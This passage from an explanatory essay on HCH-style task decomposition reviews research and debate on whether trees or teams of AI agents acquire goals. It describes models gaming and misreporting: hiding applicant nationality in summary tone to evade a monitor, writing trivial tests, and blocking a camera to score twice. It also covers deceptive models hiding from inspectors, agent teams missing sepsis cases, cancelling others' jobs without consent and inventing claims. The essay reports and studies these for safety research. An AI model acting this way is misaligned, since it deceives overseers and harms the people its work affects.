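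Voting helps only when the correct answer is the most popular one. If p is 0.4 and k is 3, the correct answer wins only 23% of the time, which is worse than not voting. The votes' errors also need to be independent. In the million-step run, the first two votes were both wrong on more steps than chance would explain, and one step took 18 rounds to settle. Discarding the confused responses removed many of these shared errors. It is hard to see what would remove them in a case like Ought's high-school activists, where every judge saw the same misleading quotations.

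MAKER is therefore good evidence that errors don't have to accumulate, at least when a correct step is easy to recognise. It isn't evidence about discovery, because Meyerson and colleagues deliberately supplied the strategy in every prompt, to separate carrying out a plan from having the insight behind it. The puzzle also avoids Harth's problem with text, since a short list of disk positions contains everything the next call could learn from a million earlier moves. Notes on a half-finished theory don't capture the earlier work so completely. A later version, in which models also proposed the decompositions and voted on them, gave promising results on multiplying large numbers. The researchers left open whether there are important problems that nobody can decompose, or whose decomposition would take too much computation to find.

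### Models that divide the work themselves

Since late 2025, researchers have built systems in which the model decides what to delegate. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) describes a kind of system in which a model opens a fresh context for a subproblem, works there and returns only the answer to the parent context. This is close to weak HCH with a language model in place of Hugh.

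*Recursive Language Models* (Zhang, Kraska and Khattab, 2025) applied the idea to texts too long for a model to read reliably. The model at the top is given only the length of the text and a short extract. It writes code that searches the rest, cuts it into pieces and calls other models on them. The researchers ran GPT-5 at the top with different limits on how many levels of calls it could make, which separates the effect of delegation from the effect of searching the text with code.

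| Task | GPT-5 alone | Code, no calls | One level | Two levels | Three levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about a code base | 24 | 58 | 62 | 66 | 58 |
| Research across 1,000 documents | 0 | 88 | 91 | 92 | 92 |
| Labelling and counting nearly every line | 44 | 36 | 56 | 57 | 58 |
| Comparing nearly every pair of entries | 0 | 44 | 58 | 66 | 76 |

On the first two tasks, most of the improvement came from code, and delegation added little. Delegation helped much more when the answer depended on nearly every line or every pair of lines. The calls went to GPT-5-mini, a weaker model, so the improvement didn't come from more capable helpers. But the last row is based on only 20 questions, and all four tasks involve finding or combining what is already in a text. With another model, Qwen3-Coder, one level of calls lowered the score on code questions from 66 to 56. *Think, But Don't Overthink*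 (2026), which repeated the core experiments with two other models, found that deeper recursion led to redundant calls, badly formatted output and very high running costs.

Those models had no training in delegation. *Recursive Agent Optimization* (Gandhi, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) trained one model to fill every role in the tree. Each copy earned a reward for solving its own task and, in some experiments, a bonus for the share of its subtasks that succeeded. When the bonus was instead based on the number of successful subtasks, the model launched many easy, unnecessary ones and its overall success rate fell.

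This recursive model did better than a model that had the same starting point but worked alone. Both trained on medium-difficulty tasks in a crafting game, where the player has to make an item's ingredients before the item itself. On hard tasks, the recursive model succeeded 88% of the time and the single model 20%, although the single model had enough context to hold the whole task. On questions that take a chain of web searches, the recursive model scored 40% and the single model 24%.

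This is the clearest evidence so far that a tree can do what the same model can't do alone, but the two weren't compared at equal effort. On web questions that both models solved, the recursive one averaged 121 steps and the single one five, so some of the recursive model's advantage may come from doing more work. The crafting game also provides most of the decomposition, since a recipe lists its ingredients. Gandhi and colleagues noted that their subtasks were mostly smaller versions of the original task, whereas real projects often need very different kinds of parts.

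The gain was much smaller on everyday office and study requests. *OneDayAgent* (Zheng, Fang and colleagues, 2026) tested one model on 104 of them with and without decomposition. The model scored 0.771 working directly and 0.804 when it first split the request into subtasks. Checking the finished work, without any splitting, also gave 0.804 and took less time. Using both gave 0.821 but increased the running time from 28 to 54 minutes. Each subtask could also use the results and files of earlier ones, so the workers were not isolated as they are in an HCH tree.

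None of these systems tests Yudkowsky's case, because their members start with more than arithmetic. A language model begins every call already knowing calculus and much else that people take years to learn. That makes the one-day limit far less severe for a tree of models than for a tree of people. The limit still applies to whatever the tree discovers as it works, because those discoveries aren't in the models' training data and have to be passed on as text.

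### Time horizons

The evaluation organisation METR measures how well AI systems complete long tasks, regardless of how they organise their work. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that METR estimates how long each task takes a human expert, then fits a curve that predicts a model's chance of success from that time. The model's time horizon is the task length at which its predicted chance of success is 50%. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's results for public models in November. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the original results showed the length of tasks that the best models can complete doubling every four months. The update added tasks that take people far longer, and some abilities are still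 improving exponentially.

A time horizon measures how long a task takes a person, regardless of how the model completes it. A model might finish a ten-hour task in a fraction of that time, either in one continuous run or by handing parts to copies, and the horizon would be the same. To attribute longer horizons to delegation, METR would have to run the same model with and without it, as Gandhi and colleagues did. METR's trend instead compares successive models, which most naturally suggests that individual models have become better at sustained work. This is evidence against the idea that long tasks require a tree, though it doesn't show that a tree would fail at them.

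The growth rate of METR's time horizons is more certain than the horizons themselves. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% under every alternative analysis. But a systematic error in the human times, as large as the usual difference between people, would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way, so a measured horizon of ten hours could be anywhere from about 4 to 23. Going from a day's work to a year's, or about 250 working days, takes eight doublings, which would take 32 months at one doubling every four months if the trend held and carried over to that kind of work.

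Models' performance on coding may not carry over evenly to work that depends on judgment. METR also gave models work of this kind, and they were weaker at it than at coding. In one task that Newsroom America described, models had to design new evaluations for AI systems, and METR's staff found none of the evaluations useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

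## Whether the whole can acquire goals that no part has

If someone asks a tree for a ten-year business plan, the tree will plan ten years ahead because the question requires it. If the next question is how to translate a letter, the planning stops. A goal of the tree's own would persist across different questions and steer the answers, including the translation, towards an outcome that nobody requested.

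By this test, neither skill at making long plans nor a shared bias is evidence of a goal. If Hugh is an optimist, every answer from his tree will be a little too hopeful, but the answers won't adjust to circumstances to bring about a particular outcome. If Hugh secretly wants to be rich and his copies all slant their answers to that end, the tree has a goal, but every part of it has that goal too. The harder question is whether a tree could have a goal that would surprise all its members. Critics have argued that it could if the members run an algorithm they don't understand, if persuasive messages prevail over true ones, or if the training that turns the tree into a single model adds something the tree lacked.

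### An algorithm that nobody in the tree understands

Yudkowsky pressed Christiano on what a large collection of small, well-meaning agents would look like before training compressed it into one model. By Yudkowsky's account, Christiano described people who live for one day, pass around the phone numbers of other agents, and have no concept of the whole. Yudkowsky called this a "Chinese Room Bureaucracy", and Christiano seemed to find the name amusing but perhaps not inappropriate.

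The name comes from a thought experiment by the philosopher John Searle. A man who speaks only English sits in a room and follows written rules for answering Chinese messages with Chinese symbols. Yudkowsky holds that the whole system can understand Chinese even though the man doesn't. If the system orders a meal, the man's taste in food doesn't affect the order. Yudkowsky argued that the man's good intentions would fail to affect the system in the same way, since people can act on good intentions only when they understand what they are doing. Suppose kind and honest people operate the parts of a Turing machine, and each may write a different symbol whenever they feel morally obliged to. They still can't steer the program, because none of them can tell whether a given symbol serves a good end or a bad one.

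This defeats the claim that good members guarantee a good whole, but it is a weaker argument that the whole will have a goal. Some process has to give the whole its goal. If the same people were running a payroll program, their ignorance of payroll would not give the program any goals.

Christiano replied that he wasn't relying on the idea that a system made of aligned neurons is aligned. He wrote that misalignment is "the result of specific optimization pressures in the system". Optimization here means a search for whatever scores best by some measure. His plan was to start with weak agents that do no harmful optimization internally, combine them in a way that adds capability without adding harmful optimization, and repeat. But he agreed that aligned agents can implement unaligned optimization, "and then we're back to square one". He thought the remaining disagreement was about how well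 cognitive work decomposes. If it decomposes well, the members can solve hard problems in steps they understand, and have less need to run a powerful search they can't understand.

In Yudkowsky's example of such a search, the tree might run something like a genetic algorithm, which generates many candidate answers, keeps the ones that members approve of most, and varies those. If the search were much more capable than the members, he expects it would find answers that manipulate them into approving. A tree that used this search on every question would meet the test for a goal, because all its answers would tend towards winning approval, even if no member wanted that.

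An obvious precaution is to tell the members not to run programs they don't understand. Hubinger favours this, and was sceptical of arguments that HCH would be misaligned, since "HCH is just a bunch of humans after all". A commenter objected that HCH would be trivially aligned if its members refused every question except simple arithmetic, so calling it aligned means little without saying how capable it is. Hubinger accepted the point but still expected that an HCH of carefully instructed people was more likely to be too weak than misaligned.

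### Messages that spread because they persuade

Wentworth described how things could go wrong without any such program. Somebody far down the tree ignores the question and sends up a message that the person at the top urgently needs to know X, followed by an argument. If the argument is gripping, the next person passes it on, whether or not it is correct. A huge tree will produce many such messages, and people who receive several have to choose which to pass on. The message that reaches the top may then be the most contagious of an enormous number, even if everyone meant well. Wentworth added that people tend by reflex to leave out evidence against their own answers, which helps those answers spread.

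The selection could be strong. Cousin_it's ten-level tree has a billion people on the bottom level. If one in a million of them sends up an urgent appeal, 1,000 appeals must each get past eight people to reach the top. If each of the eight passes an appeal on one time in ten, almost certainly none arrives. If the appeals are gripping enough to be passed on half the time, about four arrive. These figures treat the eight decisions as independent, but the eight are copies of one person, so an argument that fools one will probably fool the rest.

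Wentworth gave this example because Wei Dai had asked for one. Dai did not see why selection pressures that operate in companies regardless of people's intentions should also operate in HCH, and wanted a theory or model instead of an analogy with human institutions. Shah thought such selection could become a major problem for decomposition, but knew of no great real-world evidence that it is enough by itself to make teams not worthwhile. The example describes a plausible mechanism that nobody in the exchange had measured.

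A contagious message also does not by itself amount to a goal. In plain HCH every question starts a fresh tree, so a message's effects don't carry over to the next question. Similar messages could still spread in many trees, because every tree consists of copies of the same person with the same weaknesses. The case for calling this a goal is stronger if the members share a memory that persists between questions, or if the tree's answers are used to train a model. A message that caused itself to be kept in the memory or the training data would continue to influence answers to unrelated questions.

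One commenter suggested that HCH is especially vulnerable because its members so rarely check their beliefs against the world, and proposed putting them in a laboratory where they could run experiments on a large share of the subquestions. Wentworth said this would make him much more optimistic. He doubted that contagious messages would cripple a society of his own copies, since they would be watching for them, but he wasn't confident, and he was much more pessimistic about most other people. Experiments help less with tasks such as setting economic policy, where results come slowly.

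Another defence is to limit how much each member reads. William Saunders, another alignment researcher, explained that some input, such as a misleading philosophical argument or a blackmail threat, might corrupt one member, who would then try to corrupt others. Very short messages leave less room for such an attack. But members who read so little may be able to do complex work only by following rules whose purpose they can't see, as in the Chinese Room Bureaucracy. Hubinger doubted that a tree restricted in this way could do very much.

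### An answer that reproduces itself

In the comments on Christiano's HCH post, cousin_it raised the related worry that more than one rule for answering questions may fit the definition of HCH. The definition refers to itself, which makes HCH a fixed point. A rule f that gives an answer f(Q) to every question Q counts as HCH if Hugh, when given Q and allowed to consult f, writes exactly f(Q). If Hugh always asks f the same question Q and copies out the reply, every possible rule meets this condition.

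Cousin_it's most striking example was a "universal answer", a text that brainwashes anyone who reads it into writing the same text. If f answers every question with that text, then Hugh consults f, reads the text and writes it out again, so f satisfies the definition. Another possible solution is an HCH irrationally convinced that God exists and that the proof can't be communicated.

Under Kennaway's rule, each question passed down must be smaller than the one before. This leaves only one solution, because the answers at the bottom determine the answers one level up, and so on to the top. The universal answer also fails on any question Hugh answers without consulting the machine. If he writes "four" when asked for two plus two, a machine that replies to every question with the brainwashing text cannot be HCH.

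The universal answer comes closest to a goal of the whole, of everything critics have proposed for HCH itself. It appears whatever the question, nobody asked for it, and it keeps itself going. But it requires a text that could have this effect on a careful reader, and nobody has produced one. Kennaway's rule also doesn't stop a member somewhere in the tree from inventing the text, which would then spread like Wentworth's appeals. Cousin_it asked whether a practical approximation would arrive at the right solution. Christiano replied that if a bad solution exists, people have to rule it out, and that he wouldn't count on a method "magically finding the answer".

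### What training can add

Distillation replaces the tree with one trained model that answers every question. A goal inside that model would automatically persist across questions, which is difficult when each question gets a fresh tree.

*Risks from Learned Optimization* (2019) set out the general worry. Training searches for a model that does well on some objective, and the model it finds may itself be an optimizer, which the paper calls a mesa-optimizer. A mesa-optimizer's objective may differ from the one developers trained it on. Christiano made the same distinction in his exchange with Yudkowsky, saying that training may select a model only for doing X yet produce one that optimizes for Y.

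For amplification, Hubinger therefore asks separately whether HCH would be safe and whether the model trained to imitate it is safe. HCH's safety depends on the people in it and on whether the optimization comes from them rather than from selection among messages. A model might give the right answers during training because it is only an imitator, or because it has another aim that imitation serves for now. Both kinds of model would score equally well on the training examples, and a deceptive model might also hide the difference from anyone inspecting it.

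Hubinger considers catching this by having a human inspect the model each time the training target changes, with help from an earlier version of the model. The inspectors are at least as capable as the group that the model is learning to imitate. But the model may become more capable than that group by finding a more compact way to do the same work, and even a weaker model might escape detection. It could be easier to verify that the model is myopic, meaning that it chooses each answer by a fixed standard, such as closeness to what HCH would say, rather than by the answer's consequences.

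Hubinger also gives the example of a non-myopic model that might make its answers simpler and less useful so that the human consulting it, whose responses it has to imitate, becomes easier to predict. This would pass the test for a goal because the model's answers to every question would push towards making humans more predictable, which nobody requested and no member of the tree wanted.

Yudkowsky thought that perfect imitation of a human would avoid such problems, since it would have exactly the human's properties. Christiano did not expect perfect imitation, and hoped to rely instead on smarter overseers with some insight into the model's thinking, and on methods for finding the situations where it would behave worst. He said he would be largely convinced that his approach was doomed if either proved impossible.

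### Short-sighted parts and what they add up to

Vaniver discussed myopia in the comments on Ought's Relay report. Someone who is myopic in this sense says that two times two is four because that is the answer, and wouldn't say "five" to bring about a result they preferred. If everyone in an organisation did their own job this way, an outsider could see what was happening by following the official flow of information, and nobody would build a shadow organisation unless asked to.

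Vaniver added that a system built out of myopic parts is not necessarily myopic. Suppose one member of a tree lists five plans for a company, five others each estimate how large the company would be in ten years under one plan, and a sixth picks the largest number. Each member cares only about answering their own question, but together they have chosen an action for its effects ten years away. If the client asked for a ten-year plan, the tree is working as intended. But if a step like this became part of the standard procedure for every question, the tree would favour the company's growth even when translating letters, while the members carried on doing their jobs. Myopia stops the members from scheming for themselves, but it doesn't guarantee that anyone will notice a goal in the procedure.

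Vaniver also warned that training doesn't produce myopia by default. For example, employees learn to say what the boss wants to hear, and animal trainers joke that the animal is training them to hand out rewards.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, tested a way to train for it. Ordinary reinforcement learning favours the action that maximizes the reward now plus the rewards expected later,

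r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …,

where γ sets how much later rewards count. An action can therefore pay off by setting up something several steps on. MONA, short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", maximizes only r₁ + a₁. The term a₁ is an overseer's judgment of how useful the action will be later, made without seeing how things turn out. The model can still learn to act for the long term, but only in ways that make sense to the overseer.

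The researchers were trying to prevent multi-step reward hacking, in which a model gets a high reward through an undesired strategy that takes at least two steps. In one experiment, a language model first rewrote a loan application to remove the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected it after seeing only the rewritten text. A monitor penalized any mention of nationality. The researchers built the data so that nationality predicted the right decision every time, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time.

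With ordinary training, the model learned to convey an applicant's nationality through the tone of its summaries, which the monitor missed. It summarized a Welsh applicant's finances more favourably than an English applicant's identical finances, then based its decision on the difference. With MONA, it scored about as well as possible without using nationality, and changing the nationality on an application made no difference to its decisions. This matters for HCH because a tree also consists of steps that pass text to one another. Here, training over both steps together created a signal in the text that a reader checking each message on its own missed.

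In a second experiment, a model wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program. Ordinary training taught it to write trivially easy tests. A model trained with MONA earned less reward by the flawed measure but did better on held-out tests. In the third, an agent on a small grid had to push one box into a hole, and could cheat by blocking a camera with one box and then scoring twice. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports, from data the original team released, that one ordinarily trained agent cheated 91.5% of the time, while its MONA counterpart never cheated and did the task as intended 99.9% of the time.

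MONA doesn't stop a model from cheating within a single step, for example by hard-coding the answers that a test expects. It also gives up good strategies that no overseer would recognize, such as the move by the Go program AlphaGo that baffled experts before it proved brilliant. The approval must also not depend on outcomes. When Farquhar and colleagues based approval on what a frozen copy of the model decided after reading the loan summary, the hidden signal reappeared.

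The perfect overseer in the grid experiment is also hard to replace. When Heath substituted a learned overseer, the best run showed no cheating, but the agent did the task as intended only 11.9% of the time. These were small pilot runs of at most 3,072 training steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment, so the agent may not have learned enough to do the task well or to cheat.

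Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that although myopic training removes a reason for the model to learn long-range schemes, the model can still have them, just as a language model trained to predict one word at a time writes coherent paragraphs. This is the most important limit of their work for whether the whole can acquire a goal. Their experiments also looked for cheating on one kind of task at a time, and did not check whether a model carried an aim from one task to another.

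### Groups of agents that behave worse

Researchers have recently compared groups of AI agents with single agents running the same model. Unlike the short-lived members of an HCH tree, these agents keep working through a whole task, but the comparison still shows whether models that behave well alone also behave well together.

Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, gave the same software jobs to a single agent and to a team of one manager and eight programmers. One job was to build a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, which in this task is fatal if missed. The program had to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost below $1,000 per patient. Meeting both targets was impossible, because treating 27 of the 28 septic patients in a test set of 100, and nobody else, already costs $1,445 per patient. The job therefore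 tested how the single agent and the team would each choose between saving lives and limiting cost.

With Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable model tested, the share of sepsis cases that the team's programs caught was 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and five or less for the remaining two. The second job was to recommend news articles without spreading misinformation. Mythos Preview had the smallest gap on that job, three points, and the other models had gaps of between 12 and 17.

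The manager had split the work into eight modules, and the programmers mostly stayed within their own. They were less likely than a lone agent to run the finished program on real data, to discover that it was missing sick patients, or to fix it when they did discover this. Across all the models, the single agent led by 24 points on the sepsis job. The lead fell to four points once the researchers accounted for whether anyone had tested the program, found the harm and tried to fix it. The same behaviour explained the gap less well on the news job. Reviews by other agents did not reliably help. Putting one programmer in charge of the whole system's safety, and having the manager write a safety specification, worked best.

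Srinivasan and colleagues describe this as diffusion of responsibility. The teams behaved worse, but they did not acquire a new goal. They did drift towards saving money, but the brief had also asked for low costs. Each model's drift also varied greatly between the two jobs, which would be surprising if the group had a persistent aim. The result does support part of Yudkowsky's argument, since models that behaved acceptably alone did not make an acceptable team when none of them was looking after the whole.

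*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) studied teams in which each agent worked for a different person and the agents had to share something scarce. It compared these teams with a single coordinator that served everybody, across 77 scenarios and five models. The table gives results for two Claude models when team members could message each other. The figures in the first two rows are percentages of the best achievable result. The clinic figures are the percentage of urgent patients who got an appointment in time without another patient permanently losing theirs.

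| What the agents shared | Opus 5, coordinator | Opus 5, team | Sonnet 5, coordinator | Sonnet 5, team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A computing budget | 64 | 30 | 32 | 12 |
| A queue for releasing code | 92 | 81 | 93 | 78 |
| A clinic's calendar | 84.3 | 70.5 | 74.2 | 65.3 |

As the teams sharing a computing budget grew from four agents to sixteen, the share of Sonnet 5 agents that did anything fell from 66% to 10%. GPT and Qwen agents cancelled or cut back other people's jobs without consent several times per run, while Opus 5 never did. More than half of the runs in which Claude teams placed a shared order or booking included at least one invented claim about a person.

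Paliskara and colleagues gave the agents no common goal, and the agents did not develop one. Those that cancelled others' jobs were competing for the budget, and the idle ones were not pursuing anything. Better instructions also removed much of the problem. At the clinic, the Opus 5 team's result rose from 70.5% to 95.3%, well above the coordinator's, when every agent was told to book urgent patients the same day, act on information from any caller and finish the booking before ending the call.
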